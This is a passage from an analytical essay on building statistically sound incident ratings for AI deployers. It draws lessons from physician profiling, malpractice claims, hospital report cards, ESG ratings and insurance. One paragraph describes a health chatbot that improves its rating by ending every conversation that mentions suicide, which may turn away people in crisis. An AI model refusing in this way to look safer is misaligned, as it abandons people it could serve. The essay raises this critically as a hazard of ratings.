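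A rater with enough small deployers can give them their own prior. If small companies averaged 0.70 incidents per million, C's estimate would be 0.73 and C would again rank worst. A careful small company could fairly object that its peers' incidents are raising its estimate. Insurers normally set premiums partly by the group a customer belongs to, but readers will take a public grade as a finding about the company itself. An insurer can sensibly base C's premium on an estimate that gets 91% of its weight from other companies' records, but nobody should publish a grade on that basis.

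### The reliability of a rating

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between deployers:

**reliability = true variation / (true variation + noise)**

In the example, the variance of deployers' underlying rates is 0.035. The variance due to chance is the average rate divided by the exposure, which is about 0.009 for A, 0.035 for B and 0.35 for C. Their reliabilities are therefore 0.80, 0.50 and 0.09, the same as their credibility weights. A common minimum for reliability is 0.70. A deployer in this example would need about 23 million conversations, or about 8 expected incidents, to reach it.

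Doctors' cost ratings show what happens when raters ignore this. US health plans sort doctors into cost categories and give patients a financial reason to choose the cheaper ones. *Physician Cost Profiling* (Adams, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2010) tested such ratings with two years of claims from four Massachusetts plans. The median reliability was 0.79 in gastroenterology but only 0.05 in vascular surgery, and 59% of doctors' scores had a reliability below 0.70.

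Adams and colleagues then estimated that if a plan labelled the cheapest quarter of doctors "lower cost", 22% of doctors would be in the wrong category. A plan that gave nobody the label would be wrong about 25%, only slightly more. *Is Physician Cost Profiling Ready for Prime Time?* (Mehrotra, Adams and colleagues, 2010) reports that 50% of the internists and 67% of the cardiovascular surgeons labelled lower cost did not belong in that category.

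Many health plans rated only doctors with at least 30 episodes of care, such as a year of treatment for diabetes. This helped but did not guarantee a reliable rating, because costs vary much more for some conditions than for others. Mehrotra and colleagues give the example of two doctors with more than 250 episodes each, where reliability was almost 0.95 for one and low for the other. Requiring a minimum number of conversations before rating a deployer has the same weakness. A million medical conversations might produce enough incidents to estimate a rate, while a million conversations about parcels might produce none.

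Deciding which doctor was responsible for costs caused at least as much trouble as noise. Most plans assigned an episode's costs to the doctor who had billed the largest share. When Mehrotra and colleagues tried 11 other rules, between 17% and 61% of doctors changed category, depending on the rule. An AI rater who starts attributing incidents to providers instead of deployers should expect ratings to change on a similar scale.

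A rating can be highly reliable without measuring safety. If newspapers consistently cover one company more than another, the formula counts the difference in coverage as true variation because it recurs each year, so the more consistent the difference is, the more reliable the rating looks.

### League tables and funnel plots

League tables rank organisations from best to worst, usually without showing the uncertainty. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter warned about this in *League Tables and Their Limitations* (1996), a paper on comparing schools and hospitals. In *Reliability of league tables of in vitro fertilisation clinics*, Marshall and Spiegelhalter call institutional ranks "extremely unreliable" and warn that small institutions may be unfairly penalised or credited.

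Small organisations tend to fill both ends of a league table because their rates vary most. Suppose 100 deployers have the same long-run recorded rate, 0.35 incidents per million conversations. Half of them have 1 million conversations a year and half have 40 million. About 35 of the small ones will have no incidents and share first place. The other 15 will have at least one, which gives them a rate of 1.0 or more and puts them at the bottom. All 50 large deployers will be in between. A reader might conclude that small companies are either excellent or terrible, but many of them would move to the opposite end of the table the next year.

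A funnel plot avoids ranking. It puts exposure on the horizontal axis and the recorded rate on the vertical axis, with a line at the group average. Curved limits on either side show how far a deployer with an average underlying rate could stray by chance. The limits are wide for small deployers and narrow as exposure grows, which gives the plot its funnel shape. At an average of 0.35 per million, the 95% limits for the three deployers are:

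| Deployer | Expected incidents | Range consistent with the average | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 7 to 22 | 12 |
| B | 3.5 | 0 to 8 | 5 |
| C | 0.35 | 0 to 2 | 1 |

All three are inside the funnel. C would need three incidents, more than eight times the expected number, to stand out as worse than average. It cannot stand out as better, because zero incidents would be unremarkable for a company of its size. A deployer needs about 10.5 million conversations before a clean record is surprising enough to count in its favour.

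About 10 of 200 perfectly average deployers will fall outside 95% limits by chance. Many funnel plots therefore add a second pair of limits at 99.8%, and fewer than one of the 200 would be expected to fall outside those. A deployer outside the 95% limits but inside the 99.8% limits deserves a closer look, but that result alone does not justify accusing it of poor performance.

Very large organisations have the opposite problem, because their limits become so narrow that trivial differences count as significant, including unmeasured differences in patients or reporting. REF's *Methods for Comparing Clinical Outcomes across Institutions*, a case study from the UK's national assessment of university research, describes Spiegelhalter's remedy of allowing for unmeasured differences, so that the funnel eventually stops narrowing. For a deployer with a billion conversations, chance alone gives limits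 of about 0.31 to 0.39 per million. If unmeasured differences in use and recording have a standard deviation of 0.10 per million, the limits become 0.15 to 0.55.

This adjustment can hide real differences in safety. A rater can't tell from the data how much of the spread comes from unmeasured differences and how much from some deployers being more dangerous. A rater who attributes all of it to unmeasured differences will find hardly any outliers, even in an industry where safety varies a lot.

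### Whether past claims predict later ones

A rating based on past incidents is useful to buyers and insurers only if those incidents help predict next year's. AI incident data are too new to test this properly. Malpractice insurers have decades of closed claim histories, but Xu and colleagues note that none exist yet for AI agents.

An early study made malpractice claims look even more predictable than its data showed. *Experience Rating in Medical Malpractice Insurance* (Phelps, 1978) looked at 8,000 Los Angeles doctors who faced a total of 575 lawsuits a year. Over four years, 46 of them were sued four or more times. If every doctor had the same risk, the expected number would be about 1.8. Phelps gave it as 0.21, which is the expected number of doctors sued in each of the four years.

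Differences between specialties explain much of the rest. Phelps calculated that only four doctors would be expected to be sued four or more times if 2,000 of the 8,000 were in high-risk specialties. That figure seems to have the same flaw, because it implies that each of the 2,000 had about a 21% chance of being sued each year, and at that rate about 22 would be sued four or more times. The excess of 46 over 22 is still real, but it is much smaller than the excess of 46 over 0.21.

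*Merit Rating for Physicians' Malpractice Premiums* (Rolph, 1991) compared doctors only with others in the same premium class, which groups specialties of similar risk. The data covered 3,099 New Jersey doctors over 7.4 years. In eight of the eleven classes, paid claims varied more between doctors than chance could explain, with variance-to-mean ratios from 1.1 to 2.0. Some of that variation probably reflects workload, since the insurer didn't record how many patients a doctor saw or how many operations they did.

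Rolph used the gamma-Poisson model to turn five years of paid claims into a premium:

| Premium class | Average paid claims in 5 years | Change with no claims | With one | With two | With three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paediatricians and others who do no surgery | 0.15 | −10% | +55% | +119% | +184% |
| Orthopaedic surgeons | 1.07 | −27% | −2% | +23% | +49% |

In this model, the discount for a clean record equals the weight on the doctor's own record. A paediatrician's five-year record therefore gets a weight of about 0.10, only slightly more than C's single year. An orthopaedic surgeon with one paid claim in five years pays slightly less than the base premium, because that is about normal for the specialty.

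Premiums would have more than doubled for only 0.5% of the doctors, who accounted for less than 2% of paid claims. Rolph concluded that past claims have only modest power to distinguish high-risk doctors from low-risk ones. Rolph, Kravitz and McGuigan (1991), in *Malpractice Claims Data as a Quality Improvement Tool*, therefore considered it problematic to use past claims to choose individual doctors for education or sanctions.

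National data are more striking. In *Prevalence and Characteristics of Physicians Prone to Malpractice Claims* (2016), Studdert and colleagues analysed 66,426 claims paid over ten years. About 1% of all doctors accounted for 32% of the claims. If claims had been spread randomly across the country's roughly 900,000 doctors, those with two or more would have accounted for only about 7% of them. Doctors with three paid claims were 3.1 times as likely to have another as doctors with one, and had a 24% chance of another within two years.

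Hyman, Lerner and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Past and Future Paid Medical Malpractice Claims*, also included the doctors who started with no claims:

| Paid claims, 2009–2013 | Doctors | Share with a paid claim in 2014–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 841,961 | 3.3% |
| One | 34,512 | 12.4% |
| Two | 4,189 | 22.4% |
| Three or more | 1,214 | 37.0% |

Hyman and colleagues found that a doctor with three or more claims was 11 times as likely to have a new claim as a doctor with none. The pattern was the same whether or not a state published doctors' claims, so the main cause can't be lawyers pursuing doctors with known records.

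Yet 63% of the doctors with three or more claims had none in the next five years. Of the 33,589 doctors who had a later claim, 83% had started with no claims on record. Past claims identify a small group with a high average risk, but avoiding everyone in that group would prevent few of the later claims. *Should Medical Professional Liability Insurance Be Experience Rated?* (1990) also found, using New York data, that basing premiums on past claims would mean charging different amounts to doctors with identical true risks.

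Other information can predict harm better than past incidents do. Rolph, Adams and McGuigan (2007) found in *Identifying Malpractice-Prone Physicians* that characteristics such as specialty, training and the procedures a doctor performed were more informative than ten years of claims. The equivalents for an AI deployer might be whether a person checks the output and what the system can do without permission. A rater could use these to choose a better prior if there is evidence that they affect harm.

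Past incidents probably predict less for AI deployers than for doctors, because a deployer can replace its chatbot's model overnight, while surgeons change slowly. Even for doctors, older claims predict less than recent ones. Among doctors with claims in only one of two earlier five-year periods, 12.2% of those with claims in the more recent period had another, compared with 8.4% of those with claims in the older period. Trout and colleagues argue that loss models will always lag behind AI, because the length of tasks that AI agents can complete is doubling about every four months. A deployer's habits, such as how quickly it repairs faults, may last longer than any AI model it uses. A rater should therefore give recent records more weight and show incidents before and after a major model change separately.

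### One death and many small losses

So far every incident has counted the same. Suppose A's 12 incidents were one death and 11 minor losses, B had two serious injuries and three minor losses, and C's only incident was minor. The table gives each deployer's weighted harm per million conversations under four sets of weights.

| Weights for minor, serious and fatal harm | A | B | C | Looks worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
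| 1, 1, 1 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.0 | C |
| 1, 3, 10 | 0.53 | 0.90 | 1.0 | C |
| 1, 10, 100 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 1.0 | A |
| 1, 35, 333 | 8.6 | 7.3 | 1.0 | A |

The order in the third row is the reverse of the order in the first. The weights in the last row come from a scale that the US Department of Transportation has long used to value road safety. On that scale, a minor injury counts as 0.3% of a death and a serious one as 10.5%. An official scale is easier to defend than one the rater invented, but this one covers only injuries, as does the malpractice insurers' scale.

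Heavy weights also make the score noisier. In the third row, the death contributes 100 of A's 111 points, so A's score is about as uncertain as one based on 1.2 equally serious incidents instead of 12. Without that death, A would go from the worst score to the best.

Malpractice payments have the same problem. The median payment in Rolph's data was $30,000, but a few very large ones pulled the average up to $85,000. Within a premium class, some doctors had more paid claims than others, but Rolph found no sign that some doctors' claims were systematically larger. Including the size of payments would have added noise without helping to identify riskier doctors, so Rolph's plan used only the number of paid claims.

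The case for ignoring severity is weaker for AI. A deployer can affect how bad an incident becomes, for example by limiting how much money an agent can spend or by noticing a fault within an hour. Buyers also reasonably care more about one death than about ten wrong refunds. The safest solution is to publish two rates, one for all harm and one for severe harm, and let readers decide how to combine them. If an insurer needs a single figure for expected losses, it can multiply the deployer's incident rate by the industry-wide average cost per incident for that type of use. A rater who insists on a single score should set the severity weights before seeing any results, and withhold the grade if another defensible set of weights would change it.

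### Why sustainability ratings disagree

Commercial ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance show how far raters can diverge when each makes such choices alone. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six major ESG raters and found that correlations between pairs ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, with an average of 0.54. Credit ratings from different agencies, by contrast, agree almost perfectly.

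Berg and colleagues sorted the raters' indicators into common categories and split the disagreement into three parts:

- **Scope**, 38%: raters included different topics. One might count lobbying while another left it out.
- **Measurement**, 56%: raters measured the same topic differently. One might judge labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of lawsuits.
- **Weight**, 6%: raters gave the same topics different importance.

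Each part has a counterpart in incident ratings. Suppose B also had two near misses. A rater who includes them would count 7 incidents for B, or 0.7 per million. A second rater might exclude them and attribute one of the other five incidents to another company, which leaves 4 incidents, or 0.4 per million. The raters differ in scope because only one counts near misses, and in measurement because they disagree about who was responsible for an incident. The first rater's rate would be 75% higher than the second's before either had chosen any weights.

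Severity weights can matter more in an incident rating than the 6% suggests. ESG raters average over dozens of topics, so changing the weight of one has little effect. An incident rating may have only three or four severity levels, with weights that differ by a factor of hundreds.

Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect", in which a rater that scored a company well in one category tended to score it well in others. This could come from the same confirmation bias that affects incident coders, although how raters organise their work may also contribute.

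Two raters may disagree because they chose to measure different things. This can be useful, because a buyer who cares only about physical injury needs a different scope from one who cares about privacy. But if the raters measure the same thing and get different results, at least one of them is wrong about the facts. Readers can tell which kind of disagreement it is if raters publish their incident counts, exposure figures and weights separately.

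### Adding coding and recording errors

The Poisson intervals cover only chance variation. Coding errors and unequal recording add to the uncertainty, and a rater can give each an uncertainty factor, like the one described earlier for the recording ratio. The rater can base the coding factor, here 1.3, on double-coded records or on the error that remains after correction with a reference sample. The recording factor has to come from outside evidence, such as a search of both companies' logs.

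Assuming that the errors are independent, the rater converts each one to a standard error on the logarithmic scale, adds their squares and takes the square root:

**total error = √(chance error² + coding error² + recording error²)**

The chance error for two counts is √(1/12 + 1/5), or 0.53. A factor becomes an error when the rater divides its natural logarithm by 1.96, which gives 0.13 for a factor of 1.3 and 0.35 for a factor of 2. B's recorded rate is 1.67 times A's, and the interval around that ratio grows as follows:

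| Sources of error included | 95% interval for B's rate divided by A's |
|---|---|
| Chance | 0.59 to 4.7 |
| Chance and coding (factor 1.3) | 0.57 to 4.9 |
| Chance, coding and unequal recording (factor 2) | 0.46 to 6.0 |
| The same with a recording factor of 3 | 0.36 to 7.8 |

With so few records, chance accounts for most of the uncertainty. If both deployers were a hundred times larger, with 1,200 and 500 records, chance alone would give an interval of 1.50 to 1.85, and B would look clearly worse. Adding coding and recording errors, at factors of 1.3 and 2, would widen the interval to between 0.79 and 3.5, so A could still be worse. More records reduce only the uncertainty from chance. A rater with thousands of incidents for each deployer would learn more from applying the same search once to both deployers' logs than from another year of news reports.

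These factors also limit the differences a rater can detect, however many records there are. With factors of 1.3 and 2, a rater could call a deployer's recorded rate different from the average only if it were at least 2.1 times the average or less than about half of it.

### Broad bands and when to give no rating

People may treat 71 as better than 68 on a scale from 0 to 100. A few broad bands avoid this only if their boundaries account for uncertainty. *Incorporating statistical uncertainty in the use of physician cost profiles* (Adams, McGlynn and colleagues, 2010) compared two ways of sorting 8,689 doctors into low, average and high cost. The first labelled the top and bottom quarters, as health plans usually did. The second labelled a doctor only if their costs differed significantly from their specialty's average.

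The two methods disagreed about 29.5% of the doctors. Of the 2,184 whom the first method labelled high cost, more than half (1,154) were not significantly different from average. No doctor was labelled high cost by one method and low cost by the other, so nearly all the disagreement was about whether to give ordinary doctors a label.

Health plans avoided significance tests partly because they feared that too few doctors would get a label. That happened in vascular surgery, where the test labeled only 3 of 59 doctors, but in dermatology it labeled two-thirds. Relaxing the significance threshold from 5% to 20% raised the share of all doctors with a label from 25% to 42%, but it also produced more false labels.

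The threshold for labelling a deployer should be stricter when the label has worse consequences for the deployer. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter et al., 2011) describes how British regulators moved towards "risk-based" inspection, which uses data to decide where to send inspectors. A false alarm then leads to one unnecessary visit, so a lenient threshold makes sense. A public grade needs a strict threshold because a mistaken grade can drive away a company's customers.

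For a public rating, these rules would do:

| Label | When to use it |
|---|---|
| Not rated: too little use | The weight on the deployer's own record is below 0.5 |
| Not rated: use not disclosed | The deployer won't provide an exposure figure that an auditor can check |
| Not rated: records inadequate | Coders can't agree on the fields behind the rating, or too many records name no deployer |
| Not distinguishable from its peers | The full interval for the deployer's rate divided by its peers' average includes 1 |
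| Higher or lower than its peers | The full interval lies on one side of 1, and stays there under other reasonable priors, severity weights and attribution rules |
| Much higher than its peers | The full interval lies above 2, under the same conditions |

The full interval accounts for coding and recording errors. The cut-off of 0.5 means that at least half of the estimate comes from the deployer itself. This cut-off is a judgement, and a stricter rater could use 0.7.

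With the same factors as before, A's rate is between 0.34 and 2.2 times its peers' average and B's is between 0.45 and 4.5 times, so neither can be distinguished from its peers. C is not rated because it has too little use. A fourth deployer, D, with 90 incidents in 100 million conversations, would have a rate between 1.2 and 5.6 times the average and would count as higher than its peers. But if the rater thought that D's incidents might be three times as likely as others' to reach the database, the lower end would fall to 0.8 and D would no longer count as higher.

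A rating in which most companies are "not distinguishable" can still help buyers, though some may complain that it is useless. If A and B are not distinguishable, the incident records give no reason to prefer one to the other, so buyers should choose on other grounds, such as their own tests. The rater should print the interval next to the label so that buyers don't take it to mean the two are equally safe.

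A deployer with a bad record might also try to avoid a rating by refusing to disclose its use, or by splitting its chatbots between subsidiaries so that each stays below the cut-off. The rater should therefore combine subsidiaries that run the same system. It should also give a reason for each "not rated" result, so that buyers can distinguish a company that is too small to rate from one that chose not to be rated.

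## Validating, publishing and correcting the rating

A rater can code records carefully, measure exposure and allow for uncertainty, and still publish ratings that predict nothing. The rater should therefore test the ratings privately for a year, before anyone relies on them and before the rated companies change their behaviour because of them. It should decide in advance what results would count as failure.

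### Predicting next year's incidents

In the earlier example, there are 60 companies with 10 million conversations and an average of 3.5 recorded incidents each, and half of the variance in counts comes from real differences. The 15 companies with the most recorded incidents would have about 107 between them, and the 15 with the fewest would have about 10. Both groups should move towards the average the next year, because the luck that affected their first counts won't carry over. If the model is right, the first group will have about 80 incidents and the second about 31. If the companies differed only by luck, each group will have about 52.

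Chance could produce a gap of about 20 incidents between two groups of this size, so the rating fails if the gap is smaller than that. A sound rating should pass easily, since its expected gap is 49. The rating should also predict incidents better than a forecast based only on what each company uses its chatbot for. Otherwise, buyers could use that simpler forecast.

New York State's ratings of heart surgery passed a similar test. *The predictive accuracy of the New York State coronary artery bypass surgery* (2006) found that patients who chose a top-performing hospital or surgeon from the latest report were about half as likely to die as those who chose one from the bottom quarter. The study used public data from 31 hospitals between 1989 and 2002, according to the Commonwealth Fund's *Patients may be making fatal mistake ignoring bypass ratings*.

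Passing this test shows only that the differences persist, and differences in press coverage persist too.

### Comparing the rating with other evidence

A rater can check whether the rating measures more than publicity by comparing it with insurance losses, audits or a search of the deployers' logs. Suppose an insurer shares claim rates for 30 rated deployers. If the rating and the claim rates reflect the same underlying risk, each with a reliability of 0.5, the correlation between them will be only about 0.5 (√(0.5 × 0.5)). With 30 deployers, a correlation below about 0.36 could easily be due to chance, and the rater should treat it as a failure. English hospitals' reporting rates would have failed this test, since their correlation with adjusted death rates was −0.01.

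Claims are not fully independent of the news, because lawyers and injured people also read it. Searching the companies' own logs gives better evidence. Suppose the 30 companies with the most ordinary press coverage, such as stories about their earnings, have 150 recorded incidents, and the other 30 companies have 60. If an equally thorough search of both groups' logs finds 45 incidents in the first group and 43 in the second, publicity explains nearly all of the gap in the records, and the rating has failed. If the search finds 65 and 26, the same ratio as in the records, the gap is probably real.

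A check for size needs more care, because large deployers have more data and so should get more "higher" and "lower" labels than small ones. It is a warning sign if nearly all the large deployers get the same label while the log search shows no difference between large and small ones.

The rater should also have a new team repeat the whole process for, say, 20 deployers. This team would get only the source documents and the codebook, whereas an ordinary agreement test gives two coders the same records. The team would have to decide what counts as an incident and which deployer each incident belongs to. The rater should withdraw any label that changes, and postpone the whole rating if more than two of the 20 labels change. That limit is a judgement, so the rater should set it before seeing the results.

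### What New York's report cards did to patients

In December 1990, New York began publishing hospitals' death rates after heart bypass surgery, adjusted for how ill the patients were, and it soon added rates for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania followed in 1992. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, used Medicare records from 1987 to 1994 to compare these two states with the rest of the country. They measured how ill patients were by the hospital care each patient had needed in the previous year.

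After the report cards came out, bypass patients in the two states were 3.7% to 5.3% less ill than the trend elsewhere would predict. Heart attack patients, whom hospitals can't easily turn away, did not become healthier. This suggests surgeons were choosing healthier patients for bypass. Among heart attack patients who had been in hospital the year before, the share readmitted with heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%. Healthier patients benefited slightly.

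Dranove and colleagues also found that the sickest patients became more concentrated in teaching hospitals, which may have been better at treating them. They still concluded that the report cards made patients worse off, at least in the short run.

*Risk Aversion and Public Reporting. Part 1* (Shahian, Jacobs and colleagues, 2017) reviews the replies. Critics objected that a year's hospital spending is an odd measure of how risky an operation will be. New York's clinical records also suggested the opposite of the original finding. Between 1990 and 1992, the number of high-risk patients who had bypass surgery rose by 73%, from 804 to 1,391, while the number of low-risk patients rose by only 11%.

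This reply has two weaknesses. High-risk surgery could have grown even faster in other states, and New York's hospitals, which supplied the risk data, had a reason to record more risk once the state adjusted death rates for it. Shahian and colleagues find no compelling evidence of avoidance in the overall figures for heart surgery, but they note that such figures can miss individual refusals. In one survey of New York heart surgeons, 67% admitted refusing at least one high-risk bypass patient in the past year because of the ratings.

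The evidence is stronger for angioplasty, in which a cardiologist opens a blocked artery with a balloon. In a study by Waldo and colleagues that the review describes, heart attack patients in two states with public reporting had 19% lower odds of getting the procedure than patients in six states without reporting. Among patients who got it, the odds of dying in hospital were 29% lower in the reporting states, but among all heart attack patients they were 21% higher. The published figure covers only people whom doctors agreed to treat, so it can improve while patients as a whole do worse. Another study found similar overall death rates in states with and without reporting, so the amount of harm is uncertain.

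Labelling a hospital as a poor performer may make its doctors more cautious. After Massachusetts identified four angioplasty programmes as having unusually high death rates, their patients' predicted risk fell by 18% relative to other hospitals.

An AI deployer can improve its rating in the same way. A health chatbot that ends every conversation in which someone mentions suicide will probably have fewer recorded incidents, but some of the people it turns away may get no other help. Refusing can still be the right choice if the chatbot handles these conversations badly and refers people to better help. A rater should therefore publish the refusal rate for each type of request and check what the chatbot offers the people it refuses.

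New York later excluded patients in cardiogenic shock, whose hearts can't pump enough blood, from its published angioplasty figures so that doctors would avoid fewer risky cases. *The double edged sword of public mortality reporting* reports that cardiologists then treated more of these patients, and that the increase was larger than in comparison states. New York still treated a smaller share of them than other states did. A rater of AI deployers could similarly put crisis support in a separate category, so that serving people in danger doesn't lower a deployer's ordinary rating.

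Patients hardly used the New York ratings. Hospitals and surgeons with good results didn't gain market share, and in a 2011 survey 71% of the state's cardiologists said they hadn't discussed the ratings with any patients. But surgeons with the highest patient death rates were much more likely than others to retire or leave practice after each report. So a rating can change the behaviour of the people it rates even if its intended readers ignore it.

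In a recent review, *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026) found modest improvements in some outcomes, but also avoidance of risky cases. They did not formally assess the quality of the studies, so the review doesn't settle which effect is larger.

### Why rated companies report less

A deployer rated on its own reports can improve its score without lying by putting less effort into finding incidents. Suppose two deployers each have 20 incidents in 10 million conversations that only their own monitoring could find. The first employs enough reviewers to find 16, and the second finds 4. Both report everything they find, so their recorded rates are 1.6 and 0.4 per million. The first could lower its recorded rate to match the second's by dismissing most of its reviewers.

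Keeping confidential reports out of the rating removes the incentive to hide incidents. The model is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which pilots, flight attendants and mechanics have sent more than a million reports. NASA runs it, removes identifying details and has no power to punish anyone. Turri and Dzombak suggest in *Why We Need to Know More* that an anonymous channel could encourage AI developers and users to report incidents too.

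The main drawback of reports without names is that a rater can't use them to compare companies. Anonymity may also be harder to protect in AI than in aviation. Three companies supply most of the models, so an engineer who reads about an unusual failure may be able to guess whose system it was. For that reason, Trout and colleagues seem optimistic in calling anonymity an "eminently solvable engineering problem".

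Giving deployers credit for disclosure lets the database keep their names. For example, a rater could list minor incidents separately from the main rate if the deployer revealed them first. But a deployer that learns a newspaper is about to report an incident could disclose it an hour earlier to keep it out of the main rate. The credit should apply only if the deployer disclosed the incident before any outsider asked about it, and severe harm should count regardless of who revealed it.

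Penalties for concealment have to be large to work. If a hidden incident has a one-in-four chance of coming out, hiding it adds an average of only a quarter of an incident to the deployer's count. Hiding incidents will therefore lower the count on average unless each one that comes out counts as at least four. The rater would also have to prove that the deployer knew about the incident, which gives the deployer another reason not to look for incidents.

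Independent detection, such as the equal log searches described earlier, is the best remedy for a rating because a deployer then gains nothing by dismissing reviewers. It is also the most expensive, and many deployers will refuse the access it requires. A rater without that access can still use severe incidents that outsiders discovered and leave near misses to a confidential system.

Governments could give developers some legal protection for reporting early and candidly, and GovAI recommends testing such safe harbours. Trout and colleagues doubt that developers will voluntarily share near misses that could damage their reputations, and want governments to require disclosure of severe incidents. They also acknowledge evidence that insurers have sometimes helped customers hide damaging information to avoid lawsuits.

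### Notice and appeal

Companies that grade other firms' cybersecurity from the outside face many of the same disputes. A grader that attributes a vulnerable server to the wrong owner makes the same kind of mistake as a coder who names the wrong deployer. The US Chamber of Commerce published principles for these ratings in 2017, and most of them suit incident ratings well:

- A rated company can see its rating and the data behind it, whether or not it is a customer.
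- It can challenge the rating and supply corrections, and the rater marks the rating as disputed until the challenge is resolved.
- The rater publishes evidence that its method works, and gives notice before changing it.
- Buying the rater's services, or declining to, has no effect on the score.
- The rater protects confidential information that a company supplies during a dispute.

A rater could send each deployer its records, codes, exposure figure and draft label 30 days before publication. Someone who didn't code the records should decide any appeal. The deployer's reply should appear next to the rating even if the appeal fails.

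Appeals can introduce bias because companies challenge only the errors that hurt them. Suppose two deployers each have 10 true incidents, and for each one the coders left out 2 of those incidents and included 2 records that don't belong, so both counts are 10. If one deployer's lawyers get the 2 wrong records removed, and nobody mentions the 2 missing incidents, its count drops to 8. The other deployer has no lawyers, so its count stays at 10.

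To prevent this, whenever a company appeals, the rater should check for missing incidents as well as wrong ones. It should also let injured people appeal, and apply each ruling to similar records of other deployers.

### Separating allegations from findings

The AI Incident Database's editing rules are a good basis for wording a rating. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to use words such as "allegedly" or "reportedly" for claims in a pending lawsuit. If a company admits an event but not wider wrongdoing, editors state the event directly and remain cautious about its cause. If a court or regulator finds a violation, editors can state the finding and name the body that made it.

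A rating needs the same care because a total hides these differences. "A's chatbot harmed 12 people" would be wrong if most of the 12 records were allegations. A rater could write: "The database has 12 records of reported harm involving A's chatbot. Courts or regulators confirmed 2 and A admitted 3." As with doubtful AI involvement, the rater should also give the rate based on those 5 records alone. That lower rate isn't necessarily more accurate, because it favours deployers that settle cases quietly.

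New reporting sometimes undermines an old record, for example by revealing that a forensic report was forged. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to revise the record to reflect the doubt, and to leave a note if they change what an incident covers. A rater should also recalculate the rating, publish a dated correction as prominently as the original, and notify everyone who received the earlier version, because insurers and buyers may already have acted on it.

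The rater can also publish how many records would have to be withdrawn before a label changed. The fictitious deployer D has 90 incidents in 100 million conversations and is labelled "higher than its peers". With the same uncertainty factors as before, D would lose that label if 15 of those records were withdrawn. A label that depended on one or two records would deserve much less trust.

### How insurers plan to use incident data

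Insurers have little loss data to compare ratings with. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in policies that neither mentioned nor priced the risk. They propose that insurers build a shared database of public reports, near misses, policyholders' private records and claims. Every insurer would use the same basic format, with fields for the system, the stage of deployment, the type of harm, the estimated loss and the cause. The database would also hold technical evidence such as logs of an agent's actions.

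Insurers could also require a structured technical report before they settle a major claim, which would help coders establish causes. But the database would be less useful to a regulator because insurers, according to Trout and colleagues, have no interest in diffuse harms to society that nobody can sue over.

Competition is the main obstacle. Insurers in new markets tend to keep claims data to themselves because they think it helps them set better prices. The proposal argues that this data will soon lose its value because AI changes so quickly. That is plausible, though many of the contributors work for insurers or brokers and would benefit from a larger market. The proposal also recommends that insurers use test results to set prices, as a partial substitute for loss history.

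Since no closed claim histories exist for AI agents, Xu and colleagues tested a pricing method on 25,000 simulated episodes and 1,000 real runs of a coding agent. In the simulation, prices based on the customer, the task and the agent's actions had an average error of $569, compared with $17,700 when each product had a single price. But the "true" losses came from the method's own rules, so this result mostly shows that the prices reproduce those rules. Experts reviewed 300 of the resulting labels and accepted 295, which makes the rules plausible but doesn't show what insurers would pay.

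In a more informative test on 5,000 real coding runs, the method's risk score ranked a bad run above a good one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A rater could use the same measure to test whether deployers with worse ratings later have more incidents.

Trout and colleagues say the industry still needs to develop a standard rating schedule for AI agents. In the meantime, people can use the AI Incident Database's pages on individual organisations as an unofficial ranking. The pages show how many incidents each organisation appears in as developer, deployer or harmed party. The editing rules behind the counts are public, but the counts aren't adjusted for use or coverage. Atherton and McGregor warn that a high count may reflect a company's broad range of products or past overuse of a tag, and doesn't necessarily mean the company is less safe.

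### A checklist for someone else's rating

A buyer, insurer or regulator can put these questions to any organisation that rates deployers on their incidents.

| Question for the rater | Answer that should cause concern |
|---|---|
| Does the rating describe a trend, a comparison or an absolute rate? | "Overall AI safety" |
| What counts as an incident? | Near misses, tests and actual harm all go into one total |
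| How did each incident come to light? | One deployer's records come mostly from its own disclosures and another's from lawsuits |
| How do you decide who the deployer is? | By the headline or the name of the defendant |
| How well do coders agree on severe harm and on the deployer? | There is one average for all fields, or the only coders were two similar AI models |
| Where do the exposure figures come from? | Revenue, or company figures that nobody has checked |
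| How unequal would recording have to be to reverse the ranking? | The rater hasn't calculated it |
| How much of each estimate comes from the deployer's own record? | Less than half |
| How many deployers can't you distinguish from their peers? | None, because every company gets a grade |
| Did the rating predict the next year's incidents? | There was no test, or the rater chose the pass mark afterwards |
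| Does an independent source give similar results? | The other source relies on the same news stories |
| Have refusals or self-reported incidents changed since publication? | The rater doesn't monitor either |
| Can a company that isn't a customer see its records and appeal? | No |
| How many errors did you correct last year, and who found them? | None, or only errors that rated companies complained about |
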